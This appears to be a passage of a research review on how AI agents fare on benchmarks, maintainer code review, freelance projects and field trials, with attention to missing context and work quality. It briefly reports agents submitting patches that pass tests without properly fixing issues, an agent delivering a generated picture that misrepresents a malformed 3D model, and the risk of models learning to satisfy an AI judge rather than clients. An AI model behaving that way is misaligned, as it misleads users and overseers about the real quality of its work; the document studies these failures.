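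They illustrate this problem with examples but don't count how often it occurred, so how much of the 34-point gap it explains is unknown. Other causes certainly contributed. Manus solved 16% of the tasks that involved video, while people solved 80%, and some of the other agents couldn't open video at all. Instability stopped about 12% of tasks from running on one open-source framework. The missing context was recoverable, though, because the unfamiliar sites were public and the annotators found the answers on them. All these agents date from 2025 or before, and the evidence from Ambig-SWE suggests that newer agents recover more of this context.

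### Asking a question that someone can answer

Once an agent decides to ask, the quality of its question matters. In Ambig-SWE, Llama 3.1 asked whether there were "any existing workarounds", which produced little useful information. Deepseek-v2 asked about code details that the person reporting a bug often wouldn't know. Claude Haiku used the same three-question template for every issue. The two Sonnet models looked through the code first, then asked questions that a user can usually answer about behavior, such as what the program should do when it fails.

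Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated how much each agent learned from the answers to its questions. They represented the agent's knowledge before and after the answers as lists of numbers and measured the distance between them. Sonnet 4 scored higher than the older Sonnet 3.5 (0.171 versus 0.136), with about four questions each. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions but scored only slightly higher than Sonnet 4, at 0.179. The measure is crude because it gives vital and incidental facts the same weight.

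Other results are less encouraging. About 55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's questions on HiL-Bench were relevant to a real gap, and GPT-5.4 did no better. In LHAW, an automatic judge found fault with GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of the runs where the model asked any, usually because it had combined several questions into one. These figures may make the questions look slightly worse than they were. The simulated user in HiL-Bench replies "irrelevant question" to anything that doesn't match its list of gaps, even if a human colleague would find the question reasonable.

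How many questions an agent asks also depends on what it is told about the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that a supervisor was sitting beside it, and in others that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 runs it asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. The supervisor's answers raised its score for partial progress by 26 points and the executive's by 17, so the extra questions helped, but the average gain per question was smaller. An agent that seems poor at noticing gaps may be noticing them but avoiding interrupting the user, and a company could change that by adding a sentence to the prompt.

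### Using what the agent was told

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask the user questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 80% of the score it had with the original issues, and Sonnet 4 reached 89%. Some of the improvement may come from better questions, since the score depends on both the question and how the agent uses the answer. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku learned almost the same amount from the user, and both reached about 80% of their scores with the original issues, though Haiku is a much weaker programmer.

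A model that programs well can still fail to use the answer to a question it asked. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse on issues where it had asked for file locations (52% fixed, against 55%). In the logs, it searched the code anyway after receiving the locations and found the same files again, apparently following a fixed routine.

A clean way to test whether a model can use information is to supply all of it at the start. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 500 bodies of material that no model could have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone service. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks based on this material. A model solved less than 1% of them without the material. When given it, ten frontier models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

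Those scores understate what the models learned, because a solution must meet all of a task's requirements, which average 16.6 per task. If the requirements were independent, a model that met each with 92% probability would solve about a quarter of the tasks. Still, 8% is a high error rate for facts the model was given. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the benchmark's requirements to the task or the supplied material, usually to an explicit statement. Twelve methods meant to help models learn from such material gave only limited gains over supplying the full text.

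GPT-5.2, the newest model, solved 18.1% of tasks, well below GPT-5.1 and barely more than the older o3 (17.8%). It lost track of chains of cause and effect in long material and broke rules that the text stated plainly. Ignoring the material played a part in a smaller share of stronger models' failures, with 55% for GPT-5.1 and 66% for Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest. But misapplying the material played a part in 60% to 66% of failures for every model. Stronger models fail less often overall, so they also misapply the material on fewer tasks, but this kind of mistake has not declined faster than the others.

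A related ability is learning from one task to the next, which Patel considers the main thing current models lack. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests this with 301 tasks in six sequences and rewards systems that build up knowledge as they go. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an average reward of 0.196, and the generally more capable Opus 4.7 earned 0.183. The difference is small, but there is no sign in these results that the stronger model makes better use of what it learned from earlier tasks.

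### Instruction files that add little

If missing context causes many failures, writing it down should help, but one experiment with coding agents found no clear improvement. Over 60,000 public code repositories now contain a file such as AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how the project is laid out, which commands to run and which conventions to follow. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised success by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files written by a language model lowered success by about 2% on the same tasks, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 23%.

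The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the higher cost. But the descriptions of the repository's layout didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. Files written by stronger models helped weaker models slightly on one benchmark and hurt them slightly on the other.

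*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller test with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53% of runs without the context file and 56% with it. GPT-5.5 passed 59% without it and 57% with it. Khatri then examined runs that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one, the agent built a whole optimization but introduced a bug. In another, the solution needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code renewed it only after a request failed. The second example is debatable, because a maintainer might call advance renewal an unstated requirement if the instructions never mentioned it.

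With at most 17 tasks, Khatri's experiment would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. It did find one plausible benefit, a saving of time that a company would otherwise pay for. One repository's file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, but it solved no more tasks.

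These results differ from Lopopolo's experience at OpenAI, where moving knowledge into the repository made agents much more useful, probably because the agents in this experiment already had nearly everything they needed. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite every task description to be detailed and precise, then checked that each contained enough to solve the task. They also adjusted the tests to accept any solution that met the description, so code that ignored the team's habits could still pass. The experiment is good evidence that a general guide adds little to a complete request. It is much weaker evidence about vague requests, or about work that a colleague has to accept.

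### More context or a newer model

A few of these experiments allow a direct comparison between giving a model more information and replacing it with a newer one. The table shows the gain from each change over the older model, in percentage points.

| Experiment and starting point | Gain from more context | Gain from a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench database tasks: GPT-5.3-Codex, may ask | 81, from receiving all the facts | 12, from GPT-5.4 |
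| CL-bench: o3 | About 17, from having the material at all | 6, from GPT-5.1 with the same material |
| Ambig-SWE: Claude Sonnet 3.5, must ask | About 10, from receiving the original issue | About 22, from Claude Sonnet 4 |

Context mattered much more than model ability in the first two experiments because Trinh et al. and Dou et al. designed tasks that are nearly impossible without the missing context. In Ambig-SWE, agents could recover most of the missing details from the user or the code, and the newer model's general ability mattered more than context. Sonnet 4 fixed more issues when given condensed versions and a user to question than Sonnet 3.5 did with the original versions, although Sonnet 4's higher turn limit accounts for some of the difference.

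Tailored scaffolds make up for a weaker model on some business tasks. In the budget-approval task from *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, a tailored scaffold improved a small model's performance as much as switching to a frontier model would have. But across the 21 combinations of small models and tasks that Yang and colleagues tested, the tailored scaffold closed the gap with the frontier model in only seven. Most of the successful scaffolds added instructions or facts, but many also added tools and checks, so the gains can't all be attributed to context. The scaffolds worked best where every instance of a task followed much the same steps, so written guidance would probably help a shop more with ordinary refunds than with unusual disputes.

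### Facts that nobody thinks to state

In all the experiments with a simulated user, the researchers began with a complete written task and deleted parts of it. Someone had therefore already recognized each missing fact as important and written it down, and the simulated user had that text and could provide it. This method works for recoverable context, but it can't reproduce tacit context, which no one has written down.

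In HiL-Bench, the hotel's waiver would be on a list of gaps, and any question about the hotel's fee would get the right answer. But a real manager might have waived the fee for so long that he no longer thinks of it as an exception. If the agent asks whether there is anything special about this refund, he may say no and mean it, and remember the waiver only when he sees that the finished refund is wrong. The agent would then have failed even though it noticed the gap, asked about it and used the answer correctly.

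Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. A more forgetful or impatient simulated user would be more realistic, but the experiment could still withhold only facts that the researcher knows. The grading has the same limitation, because a test can check only for rules that its author knows. HiL-Bench also requires each gap to have one clear, objective answer, which excludes much of what experienced staff know, such as how much delay a particular customer will tolerate.

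Trinh and colleagues end by asserting that, however capable models become, some context will always remain in people's heads where no model can infer it. That may well be true, but HiL-Bench can't confirm it, because a model can get any missing fact in the benchmark by asking one good question. The high scores of recent models show that r, the chance of obtaining a missing fact, is rising for facts that people have already written down, but not how many unwritten facts a colleague could supply when asked.

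A simulated user is in some ways less helpful than a person, because it never volunteers a fact, watches the agent work or mentions that last month's refund went wrong. Agents may also infer a habit that nobody has described. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* covers a follow-up benchmark in which models learn from fragmented notes, everyday messages and records of behavior. This is closer to working out the waiver from twelve old refunds, but specialists still had to decide in advance what the records imply.

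METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors avoided this difficulty because nobody had to list what the contractors didn't know, and the maintainers who reviewed the results could apply standards they had never written down. To measure tacit context, researchers need judges who know the work and are free to reject a result for reasons they did not foresee.

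## Expert review of agents' finished work

Software tests run an agent's code and compare its output with the right answer. They don't check whether the agent rewrote a function the project already had, skipped the documentation, or solved the problem in a way that will cause problems later. The project's maintainers notice these flaws and may reject the code because of them. Clients judge commissioned work similarly, and may find a video too amateurish to use even if it matches every line of the brief.

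### Working code that nobody would merge

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared tests with human judgement on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff read 15 of its submissions, each for a different issue, and found none that a maintainer could merge without more work.

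| Problem | In the 11 submissions that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Problems with tests, documentation and formatting were about as common in the code that worked as in the code that didn't. This is weak evidence that better programming alone might not remove these problems, since only four submissions worked.

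The agent could have learned most of the standards it missed from available context. METR's staff read every issue and concluded that none required private knowledge, because both projects hold their discussions in public and have good documentation. An agent could have seen how either project documents a function by opening a few neighboring files.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each submission that passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours that maintainers had spent on an average issue. So the agent had done useful work, though the estimates are rough guesses by people who did not write the original code.

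### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR's staff had studied only one model, and they don't decide which changes these projects accept. For a second study, in March 2026, METR hired four active maintainers: two of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each of Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs software tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

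The main analysis counts every patch that failed the benchmark's own tests as a rejection and uses the maintainers' verdicts for the rest. This seems fair, because when maintainers looked at a small set of failing patches, they found a valid one for only one issue in 27.

METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. Reviewers differ, projects change their rules, and the maintainers didn't have their usual automatic checks. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment, because all the human-written patches pass the tests.

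On the adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. That gap is about nine times its standard error of 2.7 points, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time on average, while maintainers accepted about 23% of their work, or 33% after adjustment.

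The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% itself. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Across that range, the gap would still be about 16 to 30 points.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when its work was graded by the tests and 8 minutes when it was graded by the maintainers. At seven months per doubling, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. The horizons are uncertain, though, because the issues in SWE-bench Verified vary little in length and METR had to extend its curves beyond the data.

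The comparison favored the agents in some ways, because maintainers overlooked missing tests and METR deleted stray debugging files before the review. But each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR also used runs from before February 2026, when a major scaffold upgrade raised scores significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. METR guesses that the old scaffold lowered both scores by about the same amount, and it doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. Better prompting might fix many of the problems.

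### The slower rise in acceptance

The automated score rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 20 points, so the two could have risen at the same pace.

Much of the difference comes from GPT-5. It passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker. Because GPT-5 appeared late in the period, its poor reviews flatten the acceptance trend, while its ordinary test results leave the automated trend almost unchanged. GPT-5 did not lead this benchmark when it came out, so METR excludes it when counting only the leading models. The difference then shrinks to 4.1 points a year, and its standard error grows to 12.1 because only four models remain.

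The trend also depends on the project. In Sphinx and pytest, the automated score rose over 20 points a year faster than acceptance. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose 12 points a year faster than the score, though that difference could be chance.

Even if acceptance is really rising more slowly than test scores in percentage points, newer models' working patches may be no less acceptable. METR's adjusted and unadjusted results imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. If maintainers always accepted 58% of the patches that pass the tests, which is the adjusted average, a 28-point gain on the tests would add about 16 points to acceptance, and the gap would widen by about 12 points a year. The gap METR observed widened by slightly less, about 10 points a year.

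If the test results are the clean score, the models' relative degradation under the maintainers' review was roughly 42%, with no clear sign that it rose or fell. Failures on the tests dropped by about half between the first model and the last. The simplest account that fits these results, which cover only five models, is that models became much better at writing code that passes the tests, while maintainers rejected about the same share of that code.

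### A claim that progress had stopped

The essay *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a bolder conclusion from the same data. It argues that acceptance rates had not risen since early 2025, and therefore that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compares three trend lines by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each line to the other four, and measuring how well it predicts the missing one. A flat line had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a rising line.

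These numbers are too close to be conclusive. They correspond to typical misses of about 11 percentage points for the rising line and 10 for the flat one. Leaving out the first or last model also means extrapolating the rising line from four noisy points, which counts against it even if the rise is real. The flat line beat the step too, so the same reasoning would rule out a jump in late 2024, which the essay suggests may have happened.

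Readers who replied to the essay point out that the sample mixes three Sonnet models with one Opus and GPT-5, which could hide a trend among each developer's best models. The sample also ends with Sonnet 4.5, just before the improvement that many programmers noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The essay acknowledges that nobody had measured acceptance as carefully for later models. Another reader doubts that open-source projects accept even half of human contributions on the first pass. That is a reasonable objection to the level of the scores, but it can't explain a flat trend, because every model got only one attempt.

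The maintainers' reasons for rejection are more informative than the totals. The maintainers marked each rejected patch as failing to fix the issue, breaking other code, or having poor quality, which includes ignoring the project's standards. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, acceptance rose a lot, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. From 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, acceptance hardly changed, but the patches for many issues went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in quality.

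Agents can improve without raising their acceptance rate, as happened from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4. Opus 4 made fewer step errors, so more of its patches worked, but maintainers rejected them for their style. Both kinds of patch count as rejections, though a maintainer might need an hour to fix one that doesn't work and ten minutes to clean up one that does.

### Newer models and stricter criteria

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on whether a maintainer would merge their code in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 developers from 36 open-source projects spent over 40 hours per task turning their judgement into explicit criteria. Software tests, automatic checks and a language model then applied those criteria, and no maintainer read the submissions. A submission that misses any essential requirement scores zero, and one that meets them all gets a weighted score for quality.

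Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores imply about 87% on the easiest 50, so the overall score averages tasks it usually did acceptably with tasks it rarely did acceptably.

In one task, the maintainer of a C++ project asked for a new helper function to print every warning in the code. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and printed the other lines directly to the same place. Users would see no difference, but if someone later changed the helper to send warnings to a log file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there. Under the review criteria, this is a reason to reject the patch, though it would have passed most ordinary tests.

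Scores have risen quickly since. LLM Reference lists Claude Opus 5 at 53.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the hardest 100 tasks in a revised version of the benchmark. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the 34.3% for Opus 4.8 because, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives zero to runs that consulted sources containing the solution. But that stricter rule would tend to lower scores, and they rose by about 20 points in a few months, so agents are probably still getting better at writing acceptable code.

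Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced "tasteful" solutions to 33 tasks on Senior SWE-Bench, another programming benchmark. Together they solved 55 different tasks tastefully, but only 13 were common to all three. Each model therefore missed 22 tasks that at least one other model solved tastefully. If the instructions and code for those tasks had lacked an essential fact, the other models should have failed too, so most of these misses probably reflect uneven skill or bad luck.

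### Code that an agent has to extend

A reviewer may reject working code because it will be hard to change later, but a benchmark of single patches doesn't test later changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a program from scratch and then add features to it over several rounds. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python code. It then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, a more sophisticated kind of search, automatic fixes, and support for three more languages. An agent that built Python into every part of the tool has a lot to rewrite. Each round starts a new conversation, so the agent keeps only the code from earlier rounds.

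Automated tools do the scoring, but they measure some of the problems reviewers complain about. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded. The table gives results for successive models from two developers across 196 rounds, along with the average for 473 human projects.

| Model | Rounds passing all tests | Rounds passing core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
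|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Human projects | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

No model passed every test in every round of any problem. This strictest measure is harsh because tests from earlier rounds carry over, so one early mistake can make every later round fail too. But the models' average pass rate on the core tests also fell as the programs grew, from 64.6% in the first round to 35.5% in the last.

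From GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, failures on the core tests fell by about a quarter, and erosion and verbosity, which measure code quality, fell by about a third. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, failures on the core tests fell by about a fifth, but erosion and verbosity rose a little. General capability therefore doesn't seem to produce tidy code by itself. In METR's study the Claude models had the better code quality, so the difference between the developers probably comes from what each was training for at the time.

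Orlanski and colleagues also tried giving the agents a prompt that listed common forms of bloat to avoid. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average. Much of the untidiness therefore came from the lack of a stated standard rather than a lack of skill. But the share of rounds in which GPT-5.5 passed every test also dropped, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With the prompt, most models' code started out better but still got worse from round to round.

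The comparison with human projects is rough, since those are mostly established codebases and the agents' programs are small and new. The later requirements are also an unusual kind of missing context, because neither an agent nor a human programmer could know in the first round that the tool would need to handle JavaScript. Good programmers leave room for changes they can't foresee, so these failures are better classed as poor design than as missing information.

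### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as freelancers. The projects cover work such as product design, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and games, and the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the brief and the input files. Three reviewers then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

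The reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when reviewers reject nearly everything. Two reviewers who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time.

At the first test in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* shows that scores also rose within each developer's models. Anthropic's rose from 2.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2% with Opus 4.6 before the July 2026 scores, and OpenAI's from 1.7% with GPT-5 to 2.5% with GPT-5.2.

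The best score has grown sixfold, but the share of rejected projects has fallen only from 97.5% to 84.2%. Some of the improvement comes from the scaffold. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. The budget per project rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 better isolates the effect of the model, because both ran in Claude Code with the same kinds of tools. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high.

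Mazeika and colleagues sorted the complaints in about 400 early reviews, some of which mentioned more than one problem. Reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of the submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. Another drew a house from several angles, and its design was different in each.

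Few of these failures look like missing context. The brief and files for each job came from the professional who had done it, so they should contain what the job required. The benchmark also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client. The agents of 2025 failed nearly all of this work even with the necessary information, so missing context was not yet the main obstacle in design, video and similar work. Because the published categories cover only the early agents, there is no way to tell whether the complaints about Fable 5 differ.

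Agents did much better at around the same time on GDPval, where experts judged the work without knowing who had done it. Mazeika and colleagues describe the models as near human parity on its tasks, which include writing, web search and administrative work. Both benchmarks use human judges and supply the materials, so the gap in results probably has more to do with the skills the tasks require. An agent can check a memo by reading it, but to check an animation it has to operate the software and watch the result. The near parity also depends partly on well-written requests, since GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the instructions were shortened.

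On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed for a project increased. Agents finished in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that take people hours, but failed at transcribing music and playtesting a game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Time horizons therefore don't help much in predicting which of these projects agents will be able to do next.

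### An automated judge that overrates new models

Human review is slow and expensive, and the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge, an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the work. Its developers set the judge's threshold to match the human reviewers' acceptance rate for four older agents, about 3%, and then applied it to two newer models.

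| Model | Accepted by human reviewers | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly exaggerated the improvement, putting the rise in acceptance at about 15 points when human reviewers saw a rise of 3 to 5. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a bathroom that it delivered, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed. A reviewer can discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software and looking around, so an agent that can't do that reliably will miss such flaws in other agents' work too.

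METR's 2025 study suggested that the gap between tests and human judgement might close if language models became good enough judges to use in training. But if the judge misses the same flaws as the model being trained, the model could learn to produce work that the judge rates highly but the client finds disappointing. The quick gains on FrontierCode, however, suggest that AI developers make progress on code quality when someone writes detailed criteria for it.

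### Skill, local standards and taste

The table sorts the main complaints in these studies by the kind of failure they most resemble. None of the studies labelled failures this way, so the sorting is a judgement.

| Complaint | Study | Probable kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Patch doesn't fix the issue, or breaks other code | Both METR studies | Step error |
| Patch ignores the project's style or documentation rules | Both METR studies | Recoverable context, or carelessness with rules the agent had seen |
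| Program becomes hard to extend | SlopCodeBench | Step error in design, partly an unstated standard |
| Work is incomplete or inconsistent | Remote Labor Index | Step error |
| Files are corrupt or empty | Remote Labor Index | Step error, or messiness if a tool failed without warning |
| Work looks unprofessional | Remote Labor Index | Lack of skill, an unstated standard or taste |

Messy environments hardly appear in these reviews, mainly because the studies give the agent a stable copy of the project and working tools. Complaints about quality are harder to interpret because different causes can produce the same complaint. Suppose the refund agent writes to the hotel and the shop's manager rejects the letter as too stiff. That could be because the agent writes stiff letters to everyone, because it doesn't know that the hotel's buyer has been a friend of the shop for ten years, or because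 the manager likes a chattier style than most people do.

METR's human patches give a rough idea of how much taste could matter. The maintainers rejected 32% of them, compared with about 61% of the AI patches that passed the tests. So up to half of the rejections of working AI code might also have happened to human code. Taste probably explains less than that, since some human patches may have had real flaws or followed rules that the project has since changed.

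METR randomly split the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers and had only one maintainer for each of the other projects. Because no two maintainers reviewed the same patch, the study could not directly measure differences in their taste. The gap between test and review results was 18 points in scikit-learn and 43 in pytest, but that difference could come from the projects' standards or from the individual reviewers.

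It is easier to tell whether an agent lacked skill or didn't know the standard, and Orlanski and colleagues showed this by stating the standard. FrontierCode gives every agent the project's written guidelines, so missing guidelines can't explain the failures there, although unwritten conventions still could. A reviewer's comments would help show whether they did. An agent that fixes its patch after one comment about the project's conventions had the skill but lacked the information, while an agent that still fails after clear feedback probably lacks the skill. METR's agents never saw the maintainers' comments, and the agents on the Remote Labor Index could not ask a client what was wrong.

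## Field trials and businesses run by agents

People who use agents at work can supply missing facts, correct mistakes and repair tools. Field trials include this help, so they measure an agent's practical value better than benchmarks do. But the help can improve from one trial to the next, which makes it harder to tell how much of a better result is due to the model.

### Sixteen developers who knew their projects

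*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, most of them under two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

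Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The developers didn't have to use the AI, so a tool that lacked important context would have slowed them very little if they had known when to ignore it. The slowdown therefore also depended on developers misjudging the tool, or perhaps preferring easier work to faster work.

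Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and project knowledge that nobody had written down. The evidence for the last comes from the developers' own accounts. One compared the AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place. Another said the model lacked the team's knowledge of what data the code would have to handle, so it had no basis for keeping an odd-looking line that was needed for compatibility with older versions. The developer added that this kind of knowledge is very hard to convey to a model.

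That line of code closely resembles the hotel's unwritten waiver, but nobody counted how many tasks involved such a fact or how many minutes it added. The researchers also often asked developers targeted questions to follow up on their own early hypotheses, and they acknowledge that this could have biased the answers.

The slowdown was larger on tasks where developers rated themselves experienced and needed little documentation. Missing context could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that these developers were already fast. They rated their experience with that type of task, so a high rating could mean general skill. If an expert can finish a task in 20 minutes, the AI can save little time even if it has every relevant fact.

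Ordinary errors clearly contributed too. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to its code. The acceptance figure doesn't show whether developers rejected a suggestion because it had a bug or because it broke an unwritten rule. In at least one case the developer was the one missing context, and Cursor found a helper function for tests that the developer hadn't known existed.

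### An update that METR doesn't trust

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February and warned that they are unreliable.

| Trial and group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
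| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the data alone don't establish a speedup. The bigger problem is that developers chose whether to take part and which tasks to submit. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

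These refusals remove the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so the trial probably understates the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers did not finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, this would also make the speedup look smaller than it was.

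Other problems could push the estimate either way. Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, and had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with and without AI. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

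More recent figures are higher but come from weaker study designs. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate covers only one company and does not come from a randomized comparison.

### How a slowdown can become a speedup

AI could go from slowing developers down to speeding them up without getting any better at coping with missing context. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. With last year's AI it takes 71 minutes, with 20 spent explaining how the project works and undoing mistakes the AI made because it didn't know, and 51 spent on everything else, including fixing bugs. With this year's AI, the context work still takes 20 minutes but everything else takes 29, for a total of 49. These numbers are invented, but the slowdown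 of about 18% and the later speedup of about 18% are close to METR's results.

Conversely, a newer model might make as many bugs as before but work out more of the project's habits from its history, and the total time would change by the same amount. In these trials a person is always present to supply what the agent lacks, so missing context slows the work but rarely causes outright failure. A change in total time doesn't show whether the agent made fewer bugs or needed less help with context.

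Developers' tools and habits changed along with the model. During 2025 many developers moved to tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which work with less supervision. Developers also learned which tasks to hand over and how to describe them. For example, a developer who has learned to mention the compatibility rule at the start gives the model context it would otherwise lack.

The new recruits gained less from AI than the returning developers, 4% compared with 18%. This doesn't support the idea that unwritten knowledge was the main obstacle. The recruits' projects included smaller and younger ones, which should depend less on such knowledge, so the recruits should have gained more if the idea were right. However, the intervals overlap too much to rule anything out, and the two groups differ in other ways.

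### A shop that sold metal cubes at a loss

A developer who works with an agent sees most of its mistakes before they do any harm. An agent's mistakes could do harm more easily in Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, began in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator and a tablet for checkout. It chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Anthropic's Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

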